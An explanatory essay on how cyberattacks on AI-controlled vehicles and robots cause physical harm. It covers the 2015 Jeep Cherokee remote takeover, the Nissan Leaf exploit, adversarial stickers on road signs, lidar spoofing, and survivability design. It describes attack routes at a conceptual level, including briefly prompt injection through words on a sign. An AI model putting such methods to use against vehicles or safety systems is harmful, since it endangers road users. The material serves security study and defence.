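# How Cyberattacks Do More Damage When AI Controls Machines, and What Surviving Them Requires

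## Why a break-in costs more when software is in control

For most of the history of computing, victims of cyberattacks lost information, money or working time. Computers now also steer cars, move robot arms and open valves in chemical plants, so an intruder who takes over one of them can control physical equipment. The danger grows with delegated control, in which software chooses and carries out physical actions without a person approving each one. Kroll (2021) describes automation as a spectrum, from programs that rank security alerts and leave the response to an analyst, to firewalls and spam filters that act without human supervision. A driverless car is near the firewall end of this spectrum, but it weighs about two tonnes and can do physical damage if an intruder takes control of it.

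*Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, is an early statement of this worry. Thomas Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. Public debate at the time focused on superintelligent machines. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted computer scientists to study that possibility, but they pressed harder for work on five nearer dangers, including cyberattacks.

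Dietterich and Horvitz argued that AI programs are as vulnerable to attack as any other software, and that they also enlarge the attack surface (all the points at which an outsider can feed data or commands into a system). An adversary can tamper with the data a program learns from or with the preferences and trade-offs its designers gave it. The two concluded that before anyone puts such programs in charge of high-stakes decisions, "we must be confident these systems can survive large-scale cyberattacks". This is a condition on deployment, not a ban, and they did not say how much confidence would be enough or what counts as surviving. They also expected AI to help defenders, for instance by learning to recognise malicious programs. In 2022, Horvitz told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the vulnerability of AI systems to attack was one of four areas in need of closer study.

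### Three ways in

The oldest route into a machine is malware, software that runs on a machine against its owner's interest. Some malware, called a worm, copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. An attacker can use either without touching the AI. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) points out that an autonomous machine's visible functions run on many layers of ordinary software, and that most such machines have a network connection for maintenance and upgrades. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example in which the administrator of an office robot opens an emailed brochure about model trains. Malware in the brochure steals her username and password when she next logs in to the robot's console, and whoever buys them can command the robot with all her privileges. The robot's maker guarantees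 that nobody can hack it, and its operating-system core is formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to meet a written specification. That proof does not protect the robot from someone who has the right password.

Attackers can also manipulate what the software receives through cameras, microphones or text, without altering the software itself. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model misreads it. Prompt injection, the equivalent for language models, plants text, speech or images where the model will take them as instructions. Cruder methods may also work. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science* (Hager, Bryant, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical driverless armoured truck. Robbers would have good reason to stop or divert it by creating conditions that its training never covered. They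 would not need a password, and they would leave no malware on the truck's computer for an investigator to find.

Attackers can take the third route, corrupting the training data or the model itself, before the machine is put to use. If someone adds a few hundred pictures of workers in yellow vests, labelled "empty floor", to the collection from which a warehouse robot learns to recognise people, the robot may still pass every test that includes no yellow vests. Hager and colleagues warn that such corruption is hard to detect because engineers have few ways to test a trained model. Tampering with the preferences that Dietterich and Horvitz mention would be just as hard to detect, because a driving program that gives slightly too little weight to the distance from the car ahead contains no faulty line of code.

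In practice, the routes of attack overlap, because a flaw in ordinary software can let an attacker falsify what a machine perceives. Topcu and colleagues report that researchers have found security holes in the image-processing libraries that machine vision depends on. An attacker can use these holes to alter incoming sensor data or run their own code on the machine.

### What the loss depends on

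How much damage follows from a break-in depends on the harm at each machine, the number of machines hit together, and the time until someone stops the attack. If the damage builds up at a steady rate, the loss is simply the product

L = h × N × T,

where h is the harm per machine per hour, N the number of machines and T the duration in hours. Real attacks are less regular. When a worm spreads, N itself grows with T. When a car crashes, nearly all the harm falls in the first seconds, and a rescue after ten minutes comes too late to reduce it. The formula still helps to show where delegated control makes a difference, and it makes one in all three places.

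Harm per machine rises when software is in control because its commands move mass or release energy. A two-tonne car at 30 metres per second carries 900 kilojoules of kinetic energy, which the brakes or a collision must absorb. That energy grows with the square of the speed, so a false command that is harmless in a car park can be fatal on a motorway. Operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as power grids and chemical plants, controls far larger flows of energy. Little of this is specific to AI. Two researchers remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 while a human was driving it. Computer control is enough for a break-in to have physical effects, and AI matters here mainly because it brings more machines, and more of their functions, under that control.

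A break-in affects more machines when software controls them, because copies of the software share flaws. Brundage and colleagues describe two ways a single attack could cause simultaneous failures on an otherwise implausible scale. One AI system on a central server could control many robots, or many robots with identical AI systems could meet the same stimulus. Their worst case is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many machines fail at once because they share a flaw or a service.

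Average failure rates can hide the risk of many machines failing at once. If 1,000 cars each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and their faults are unrelated, about one car fails per day and fifty will practically never fail on the same day. If the cars instead share a single flaw that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing itself on a given day, the long-run average is still one failure per day, but all 1,000 cars fail together about once every three years. When an attacker can trigger the flaw, even that figure understates the danger, because the attacker chooses when the cars fail.

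The last factor is time, and this is where the absence of a person matters most. The controller of a semi-autonomous weapon watches it and can hit a kill switch, but a fully autonomous weapon could do significantly more damage before anyone can intervene, according to Gizmodo's summary of a report by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Scharre was worried about hacking and spoofing, among other causes of such damage. AIwire (2017) quoted the security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying that the issue was less about AI than about how soon someone can turn a weapon off, and whether that takes a second, an hour, a day or forever.

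For some machines, even a short pause for a human decision is too long. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, proposes a law giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for time-critical defence. Hager and colleagues use the example of a car travelling at 60 miles per hour that needs an answer from a remote computer. In five seconds that car covers about 134 metres. Nobody could approve each of its braking decisions in time, so requiring human approval for every action would in effect ban driverless cars.

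Designers therefore look for substitutes that work at the machine's own speed. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested a separate process that continually observes the system, checks its behaviour against the designers' intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm. This sort of device is now called a runtime monitor, a simple, separate program that overrides a complex controller when it leaves safe limits. It helps against an intruder only if the intruder cannot also reach the monitor. Operators of driverless cars also use remote assistance, in which people advise a car from a distance when its software can't determine what to do. Because the car has to request this help, a hijacked car may never receive it.

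Brundage and colleagues write that an attacker who subverts AI in control of key systems could "potentially" do more damage than if people had been in control. They based that forecast on the properties of the technology and had no record of such attacks to measure.

### Wiped laptops and braking cars

A comparison with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. In the first attack, malware wipes a company's 1,000 laptops at a rate of ten per minute, and each laptop costs €1,500 in repair and lost work. In the second, an intruder breaks into the service that sends commands to a fleet of driverless cars and orders the 1,000 that are on motorways to brake as hard as they can. The order reaches all of them within a second. One car in twenty is hit from behind. Each collision causes €30,000 in damage, and one collision in ten kills somebody.

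| | Laptops | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines reached | 1,000 in 100 minutes | 1,000 in one second |
| Direct result | 1,000 wiped disks | 50 collisions |
| Loss if nobody intervenes | €1.5 million | €1.5 million and 5 deaths |
| Loss if staff cut the connection after 10 minutes | €150,000 | €1.5 million and 5 deaths |

The two attacks are set up to cause the same amount of property damage, but only the attack on the cars kills people. They also differ in how much a quick response helps. A technician who notices the wiped laptops after ten minutes can prevent nine-tenths of the financial loss, while a technician at the car company who reacts just as quickly can't prevent any, because the collisions have already happened.

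That contrast depends partly on the numbers chosen. If the laptops also took their orders from a central server, an intruder could wipe all of them in a second, and the technician's alertness would help no more than her colleague's. Computer departments do run such servers. Even then, the company could buy new disks and restore its backups, and most of the staff would be back at work by the following week.

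If each car in the example had an attentive driver and a pedal that overrides the false command, and half of the drivers reacted in time, collisions would fall from 50 to 25 and expected deaths from 5 to 2.5. That reduction comes from a thousand people each acting within a second or two on what they can see, and a remote control room cannot reproduce it.

### Fallible people

People are unreliable safeguards in many ways. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an unrealistic soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, feels no fear or anger and reliably acts on that reasoning. He cites decades of psychological research as showing how much bias, emotion and bodily limits distort real decisions, especially in danger. He expects machines to comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do, and much of his reasoning would also apply to tired drivers and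 to control-room staff at four in the morning. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves noted that airline accidents have happened after pilots took over from an autopilot without clearly understanding the situation. Attackers also often deceive people, as they did when the robot's administrator opened the brochure. A paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, concludes that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm from autonomous weapons.

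All of this weakens the argument about time. A driver who is looking at a phone will not override the software, and a design that relies on her to do so is unsafe. The other two factors are unchanged. A car has the same mass whether a person or software steers it, and tired drivers make their mistakes separately, on different roads and at different hours. An attacker could try to mislead many drivers at once, say with a false route in a navigation app, but they would not all respond alike, and some would see from the road that the route was wrong.

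A stronger reply in favour of delegated control concerns averages. Defense One (2015) describes hypothetical self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90 per cent, although a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remained. In a country with 10,000 road deaths a year, such cars would save 9,000 lives. Even if an attack killed 500 people once a decade, an average of 50 a year, the country would still be far better off.

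That reply is sound as long as something limits the size of the worst attack. A good record on ordinary days doesn't limit it, because ordinary accidents don't strike every car at once. At the braking example's invented rate of one death for every 200 moving cars, an order sent to two million moving cars would kill about 10,000 people, more than the cars save in a year. So the dispute depends largely on how many machines a single break-in can reach, and average safety figures are little help in estimating that.

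### What it means to survive

In 1997 Robert Ellison and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute defined survivability as a system's capability to fulfil its mission, in good time, in the presence of attacks, failures or accidents. They assumed that some attacks would succeed. *A Case Study in Survivable Network System Analysis* (Ellison, Linger and colleagues, 1998) applied the definition to a working system, on the principle that essential services must continue even after intruders get in. A survivable system keeps its essential functions going during an attack and restores the rest afterwards.

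Survivability has three parts. Resistance keeps attackers out or confines them. Recognition detects an attack and establishes how far it has gone. Recovery maintains or restores services during and after the attack. Richard Pethia, a colleague of Ellison's, explained the idea for a general audience in Route Fifty's *Security's goal is to protect the mission, expert says* (2000). He compared the security of the day to a cookie with a hard crust and a soft centre, and said that the mission must survive, "not any individual component, not even the system". Under attack, services should degrade gradually and not collapse all at once. Pethia also asked for diversity and redundancy. Fleets of identical machines need both, because an attack that defeats one computer will also defeat a backup running the same software.

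An office's mission might be to pay wages and answer customers, so it can rely heavily on recovery after an attack. A car's essential function is to avoid hurting anyone, and a backup cannot undo an injury or death. A car must therefore depend mostly on resistance, and on recognition within a second or two. When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it should enter a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop. This is gradual degradation for one car, but it works less well for a city when a whole driverless fleet does it at once, as has happened in San Francisco and Wuhan.

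An attack can be large-scale in three ways. It can hit many machines, as a worm does when it spreads from one to the next. It can hit a shared service, such as an update server or a remote-assistance centre, so that one break-in affects every machine that depends on it. It can also last a long time, as in a sustained campaign where the attackers return with a new method each time the defenders close a hole. Topcu and colleagues judged in 2020 that attackers held the advantage over defenders, since they can alter an old attack to get round a new defence and need to find only one weakness among many. A car that withstands a red team, experts hired to attack a system and find its weaknesses, may still be vulnerable later, because the next software update changes the car and attackers may have changed their methods by then.

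## A car taken over from a distance: the 2015 Jeep Cherokee

Researchers Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, took over the Jeep. Fortune (2015) reported that they broke into the car from miles away while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who had volunteered for the test, drove it on a highway. They cut the transmission and later shut down the brakes, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

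Carmakers had dismissed earlier work of this kind. In 2010, researchers at two American universities shut off a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by sending messages into its internal network. Critics replied that anyone with that much physical access could cut a cable instead. The same groups broke in remotely a year later but did not name the car. When Miller and Valasek then took control of a Ford and a Toyota over a wired connection, Toyota said that its real concern was wireless attacks from outside the car and that it believed its systems were secure. Miller and Valasek responded with the remote attack on the Jeep. They had compared the designs of many models and picked the Jeep because it combined a large attack surface with a simple internal network and many computer-controlled functions, so it was not a typical car.

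### From the mobile network to the brakes

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes each barrier between an outsider and the car's controls. The Jeep's entertainment unit, the touchscreen computer that runs the radio and navigation, had a mobile data connection through the American operator Sprint. Nobody could reach it from the open internet, but any device on Sprint's network could contact any other in the country, and Valasek, in Pittsburgh, reached the Jeep in St Louis. The two researchers had expected Sprint to block traffic between its customers' devices, so they had bought miniature base stations, of the kind that operators supply to homes with poor reception, which they turned out not to need.

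The entertainment unit had a service for passing messages between its own programs, which also accepted connections over the mobile network without a password. The researchers could use it to run their own code on the unit's main processor. This let them control the radio, screen and air conditioning and read the car's location, but they could not yet control the brakes.

In a modern car the brakes, steering and engine each have a small computer, and these computers exchange short messages over a shared network called the CAN bus (for "controller area network"). The Jeep had two such networks, one mainly for driving and one for comforts such as heated seats, and the entertainment unit was connected to both. The entertainment unit's main processor could not send CAN messages; only a separate chip could. But the main processor could install new software on that chip, and the chip did not require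 a digital signature, the cryptographic proof that software comes from its maker. If it had, the separation would have been a serious obstacle. After studying the chip's software for several weeks, Miller and Valasek replaced it with a version that passed on their own messages.

### What they could do at speed

The control units were the last barrier, and they limited what the researchers could do. The researchers could work the indicators and door locks and falsify the rev counter using the ordinary messages that circulate whenever the car is running. To stop the engine or disable the brakes, they needed diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for tests and which most control units ignore once a car exceeds 5 to 10 miles per hour. A car at 10 miles per hour has about one forty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), so this rule greatly reduced the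 possible harm per machine.

The Jeep could park itself and brake to avoid a collision, so ordinary messages could control its steering and brakes. But when the brake computer received the researchers' order to brake alongside the genuine system's order not to, it switched off collision prevention. (A Toyota Prius they had tested earlier acted on whichever message arrived more often.) The parking system also shut down when messages conflicted. The researchers could get round this by first silencing the genuine control unit, but that took a diagnostic message, so they could steer the car only at low speed.

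Given these limits, the brake failure before the Jeep went into the ditch most likely happened at low speed. But Valasek and Miller note that an attacker might get past the low-speed rule by forging the speed reading, and that they put little effort into this part of the work because their aim was to prove remote entry.

### How many cars, and how the hole was closed

To estimate how many vehicles had the flaw, they borrowed a method from biology. If a biologist marks 100 fish, releases them, nets another 100 and finds ten with marks, then marked fish make up about a tenth of the lake, which must hold around 1,000. Miller and Valasek scanned Sprint's network and found 2,695 vehicles, of which 21 turned up twice. They used a refined version of the fish formula,

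N ≈ (M − 1)(C − 1) / (R − 2),

where M is the number marked, C the number in the second catch and R the number caught again. With 2,695 for both catches and 21 for the repeats, the result is about 382,000. Adding and subtracting one standard error gave them a range of 292,000 to 471,000.

The recall covered 1.4 million vehicles, and the researchers conceded that their estimate was "a bit low". One likely reason is that cars on the road all day show up in scans more often than cars parked in a garage, which produces extra repeats and lowers the estimate. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the recall included every vehicle with the affected radios, whether or not it was using the mobile network.

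Valasek and Miller also realized that the flaw made a worm possible, because an infected car could search the network for others to infect. They did not build one, and they begged their readers not to.

The researchers had told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014, and in May 2015 they added that it was reachable over the mobile network. The company released a software fix on 16 July, five days before *Wired* published its story. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened an investigation by the American road-safety regulator, records Fiat Chrysler's statement that Sprint, the mobile operator, closed the connection remotely on 22 July. The researchers date the block to 24 July. This one change at Sprint protected connected cars across the country from long-range attack without anyone touching them. An attacker could still try from close by, over the car's Wi-Fi or with a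 miniature base station.

Closing those short-range routes took far longer, because owners had to install the fix from a USB stick or visit a dealer. By October 2015 about 537,000 of the 1.4 million vehicles, or 38 per cent, had the fix, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the figure at nearly 99 per cent by July 2017.

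### What the driver was worth

When the transmission cut out on the highway, Greenberg could still steer and brake, and the researchers had not demonstrated a way to disable either at that speed. A driver in that position notices the fault at once and can coast to the side of the road. When the researchers disabled the brakes at low speed, the Jeep went into a ditch even with a driver at the wheel.

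Two of the Jeep's defences depend on having a human driver. Its control units could reject diagnostic messages and steering commands from the parking system at 70 miles per hour, because neither is needed at that speed. A driverless car has to accept steering and braking commands from a computer at every speed, so an intruder who controls that computer can do harm with normal messages. The Jeep also responds to conflicting orders by switching off the automatic function, which is safe if a person is ready to take over. A driverless car needs a second system, out of the intruder's reach, that can at least bring it to a stop.

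Valasek and Miller had already noticed in their earlier work that they could turn a steering wheel with computer messages only because carmakers had added automatic parking and lane keeping, which require the steering to accept such messages.

### Ten years later

In 2016, Tencent's Keen Security Lab remotely attacked a Tesla Model S, both parked and driving, and presented the attack in *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus* (2017). Kaspersky's *Modern vehicle cybersecurity trends* (2025) reports that most carmakers have learned from the Jeep attack and now divide a car's network into zones, with a central gateway that filters traffic between the entertainment unit and the critical systems. UN Regulation 155 has also made cybersecurity a condition of approval for new models in many countries. A gateway cannot stop attacks that use altered road signs or false laser echoes, because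 these enter through the car's own sensors.

The Nissan Leaf gives an idea of how much such measures achieve. *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025), presented at the Black Hat Asia conference, describes an attack by the security firm PCAutomotive on a car built in 2020. The attack started with a flaw in the entertainment unit's Bluetooth software, so the attacker had to be near the car once, while its pairing menu was open. After that, the attacker could control the car over the internet. The chip that sends CAN messages accepted only signed software, which would have blocked the trick used on the Jeep, so the team exploited a programming error in the genuine software instead. The Leaf also had a gateway, but its filter let diagnostic messages through to the other networks.

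The commands they list control the mirrors, door locks, horn, wipers, lights and steering wheel. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) adds that the steering worked while the car was moving, though it gives no speed. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* also includes braking, but the presentation lists neither the brakes nor the accelerator. The Leaf was harder to break into than the Jeep, and because an attacker has to visit each car, reaching thousands would be difficult. The companies communicated no better. PCAutomotive sent Nissan its findings in August 2023, and 13 months later Bosch's security team said it had heard nothing about them from Nissan.

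A second case from 2025 is more worrying for fleets. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) summarises a security audit of an unnamed carmaker. The auditors entered through a contractor's public website, found poorly protected passwords, and reached the servers that communicate with the cars. From there they could load altered software onto a car's communication unit and reach its CAN bus. Kaspersky claims that an attacker could have forced gear changes or switched off engines while cars were moving, and that the flaw exposed all of the manufacturer's connected cars. Outsiders cannot check these claims because Kaspersky, which sells security products, published few details. Remote updates would have spared Jeep owners from using USB sticks to install the fix, but if Kaspersky is right, this carmaker's ability to update cars remotely also gave an intruder a way into all of them at once.

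Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest that pays for previously unknown flaws, has produced less serious results. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports $1,047,000 in prizes for 76 flaws, up from $886,250 for 49 in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (Zero Day Initiative, 2025). Most of the targets were chargers and entertainment units sold as accessories. Childs lists only one successful attack on a Tesla, which went through a USB port into the entertainment system, and no entry that reached steering or brakes. Contestants attack what the organisers offer prizes for, so the results show that entertainment units remain easy to break into but are little evidence of how well the gateways behind them resist attack.

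### Has anyone done this with malicious intent?

Researchers carried out all of these break-ins, with months to prepare, their own cars or parts to practise on, and no fear of arrest. Their demonstrations prove that a takeover is possible, but they don't show how often one will happen.

Few real attacks are on record. In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler said that no unlawful remote hack of any of its vehicles had ever occurred, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. NHTSA opened its file with no complaints, crashes or injuries, and the only incident listed was the demonstration. Ten years later Kaspersky wrote that deliberate attacks on the safety of vehicles "have not become a common occurrence" and that real cases were either attacks on a vehicle, typically to steal it, or modifications made for its owner.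 That wording leaves room for rare exceptions, but none of these sources describes a malicious remote takeover of a moving car. Such a takeover could also go unrecognised. The Leaf's entertainment unit, for example, had no intrusion detection, and a crash investigator who found no mechanical fault might well blame the driver.

Cost explains part of this. Valasek and Miller call the Jeep attack the culmination of three years of research. The Leaf team built its test bench from eBay purchases and parts from a Budapest scrapyard, so equipment was not its main expense. The main expense is skilled labour. Kaspersky points out that criminals cannot yet buy ready-made malware for vehicles. Until someone sells it, each of them would have to pay for the research alone.

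Quick patching is a weaker explanation, because the Jeep's exposed service stayed reachable for nine months after the researchers first reported it, and Nissan took more than five months just to confirm the Leaf's flaws. If no criminal used the Jeep flaw in that time, that is more likely because few people knew of it and those who did had nothing to gain.

Lack of profit is the most convincing reason, but it applies only to criminals who want money, not to a hostile state or someone with a grudge. Kaspersky notes that private owners might refuse to pay a ransom, and that an attacker who endangers lives risks a much harsher sentence than one who locks an insured company's files. It expects taxi, car-sharing and other fleets to be more tempting targets, because their vehicles often carry identical add-on equipment and the owner could lose a great deal at once. A driverless taxi company runs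 such a fleet, and it has no drivers to limit the harm while it decides whether to pay.

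## Altered signs and false laser echoes: attacks on what a vehicle sees

An attacker can use a sticker on a road sign or a laser at the roadside to feed a driverless taxi false information without hacking into its software, which will then steer and brake based on it. Fooling a moving car reliably is difficult, and recent tests suggest that it is harder with signs than with lasers.

### How an attacker finds the change

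An image-recognition model receives a picture as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, from 0 to 1. It returns a probability for every label it knows. During training, engineers adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce its error on pictures with known labels. An attacker can run a similar procedure in the other direction, leaving the model as it is and adjusting the picture to increase the error. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

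maximise J(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original picture and y its correct label, such as "stop sign". The change δ is a list of amounts to add to the pixel values. The model is f, so f(x + δ) is its output for the altered picture, and J measures how far that output is from the correct label. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows, usually to keep people from noticing the change. A common measure of size is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

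Small changes to a picture can have large effects because it contains so many numbers, about 150,000 for one that is 224 pixels square with three colour channels. If an attacker shifts each number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the model's error, a person would barely notice, but the shifts add up inside the model. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the right direction for every pixel at once. Without them, the attacker must work out the change on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. When a language model controls the vehicle, an attacker can skip the calculation, because the model may follow plain words on a sign.

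### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied this method to real road signs. A camera may not register very faint changes, and it views a sign from changing distances and angles, against a background the attacker can't control. The team therefore searched for one small change that, on average across many photographs of the sign, produced a wrong answer chosen in advance. Some of the photographs were distorted by computer to imitate other conditions. The team confined the change to the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. The resulting stickers resembled graffiti or abstract art, which drivers are used to ignoring.

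They tested the stickers on two sign classifiers they had built, one for American signs and one for German signs plus the American stop sign. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. On the road, they filmed with a smartphone mounted on a car, driving towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows the share of pictures in which the classifier read the stop sign as the speed limit the team had chosen.

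| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Moving car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-size printed poster | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American | 67% | not tested |
| Abstract-art stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

No car acted on any of the classifiers' readings, and these rates come from conditions that favoured the attack. The team had full access to both classifiers and cropped every picture by hand so that the sign appeared as the attack expected. With rougher automatic cropping, the abstract-art stickers produced the chosen speed limit in 70 per cent of pictures on the American classifier and 60 per cent on the German one, although both still misread the sign at least 90 per cent of the time.

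A real car must also find the sign in the scene before reading it, using a model called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, a 2017 paper, objected that the attack failed at this step. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method had fooled YOLO, a widely used detector.

Others then attacked commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in a real car under real driving conditions. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) mentions that researchers in 2020 subtly altered a speed-limit sign, which fooled the Mobileye camera system in Tesla cars and made the cars speed up by 50 miles per hour. Because each attack targeted a single product, these results don't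 show how a typical car would respond.

### Most of the attacks failed on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from top-selling brands in the United States. Two of the models could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. The researchers reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, which use stickers to make a car miss a real sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used two publicly available detectors to compute the stickers. They then drove each car towards the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking garage, three times for each combination of car and sticker design.

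Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 failed on every run, and the two that always worked both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported for transfer to unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is memory. In a separate test, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still treated the sign as present. These cars keep a sign in memory until they have driven past it, so an attack that uses a sticker to hide the sign fails if the car recognises the sign even once on the approach.

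Suppose the car has m chances to recognise the sign as it approaches, and the sticker works with probability p at each one, independently. The sign then stays hidden throughout with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.5 and m = 5, that is about 3 per cent. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once in the five chances, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, or about 97 per cent. Remembering signs therefore makes real ones harder to hide but also makes false ones easier to plant.

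Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula to reassess the older attacks. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in 57 per cent of frames on average when the attacker knew the model's parameters, but in only 10 per cent between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. The estimated success rate falls to 6.6 per cent when the calculation includes memory.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every attack. The only car that the stickers fooled had memory. The attacks probably also failed because the attackers had to guess how the cars' software worked. The slow speed may have helped the cars too. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour and less than 4 seconds at 30, so a car with memory had about six times as long to register the sign as on an ordinary street.

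The results are reassuring about hidden signs, but Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the production cars. When they applied their formula to six public models that the attackers had not used to design the stickers, one published method planted a false stop sign 64 per cent of the time and hid a real one only 12 per cent of the time. A false stop sign could make a car brake where the driver behind doesn't expect it. A stored map of the real signs would be a useful check against both attacks, except where road crews have changed the signs since the last update.

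A sticker also stays on the sign after the attacker leaves. It may affect every passing car that runs the vulnerable software until somebody cleans the sign.

### False echoes from the roadside

Most driverless cars also carry lidar, a sensor that sends out infrared laser pulses and times their echoes. Each echo gives the distance to one point, and together the points form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. An attacker with a laser can add false echoes, which may look like an obstacle, or drown out the real ones so that an obstacle disappears from the point cloud.

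*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes early experiments in which researchers replayed false echoes without tailoring them to the software, Baidu's Apollo driving system. None of the echoes made Apollo detect an obstacle, partly because a real vehicle fills a much wider angle with many more points than they did. Later attacks worked better, but only on targets that were still or moving at walking pace, and from at most 15 metres away.

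In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a lidar on a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, starting from about 110 metres away. Their roadside device located the lidar by the infrared light it emitted and followed it with a motorised laser. They tried to hide a pedestrian who stood 10 metres from the device and, for safety, 2 metres outside the driving lane. A human drove the car. The team recorded how often the detection software missed the pedestrian, first with the Livox Horizon, an ordinary modern lidar, and then with the Hesai AT128, which adds a protection called pulse fingerprinting.

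| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

On the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at 60 kilometres per hour. A car at that speed that first detects a pedestrian at 10 metres and brakes at once can lose only half its kinetic energy before reaching him, so it would still hit him at about 42 kilometres per hour.

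A lidar with pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and ignores echoes whose gap doesn't match. Manufacturers introduced it to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Sato and colleagues defeated it by firing so rapidly that some of their pulses matched by chance, with pauses to keep the laser from overheating. Their results on the AT128 are clear beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the 50 per cent figure at that range isn't evidence that the attack worked. Eye safety limits how much manufacturers can strengthen the fingerprint, because extra pulses expose bystanders' eyes to more laser power.

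The team also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when it wasn't under attack, but hit the car during the attack, at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. In another test, at 15 kilometres per hour, a false wall made the vehicle stop and kept it stopped for as long as the attack lasted. Creating a false wall requires precise timing, which many newer lidars prevent by varying when they fire, so this attack mainly threatens older sensors.

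The fast tests showed that detection fails, and the slow tests showed that such a failure can lead to a collision. The team did not attack a driverless car at 60 kilometres per hour, so a collision at that speed is an inference. It is a reasonable one for a car that relies on one lidar, but a commercial robotaxi may have defences that the team did not know about. The team informed several companies before publishing. The device also assumes a straight, flat road and tracks a single lidar, so an attacker would need more equipment to hit more cars at once.

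Newer work adds targets and methods. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses false echoes to mislead a vehicle about its own position, and reports errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes a successor to this attack, intended to depend less on the surroundings. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) replaces the attacker's laser with mirrors. Pulse fingerprinting would probably not help against mirrors, because they redirect the lidar's own pulses.

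### Training on attacked inputs

One defence for the models themselves is adversarial training, which makes the attacker's search part of the training. For each training picture, a program first looks for the small change that causes the largest error. Engineers then train the model to give the correct answer on the altered picture, and they repeat both steps many thousands of times. The goal is to find the parameters θ that solve

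minimise, over θ, the average of [the maximum of J(f(x + δ), y) for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε].

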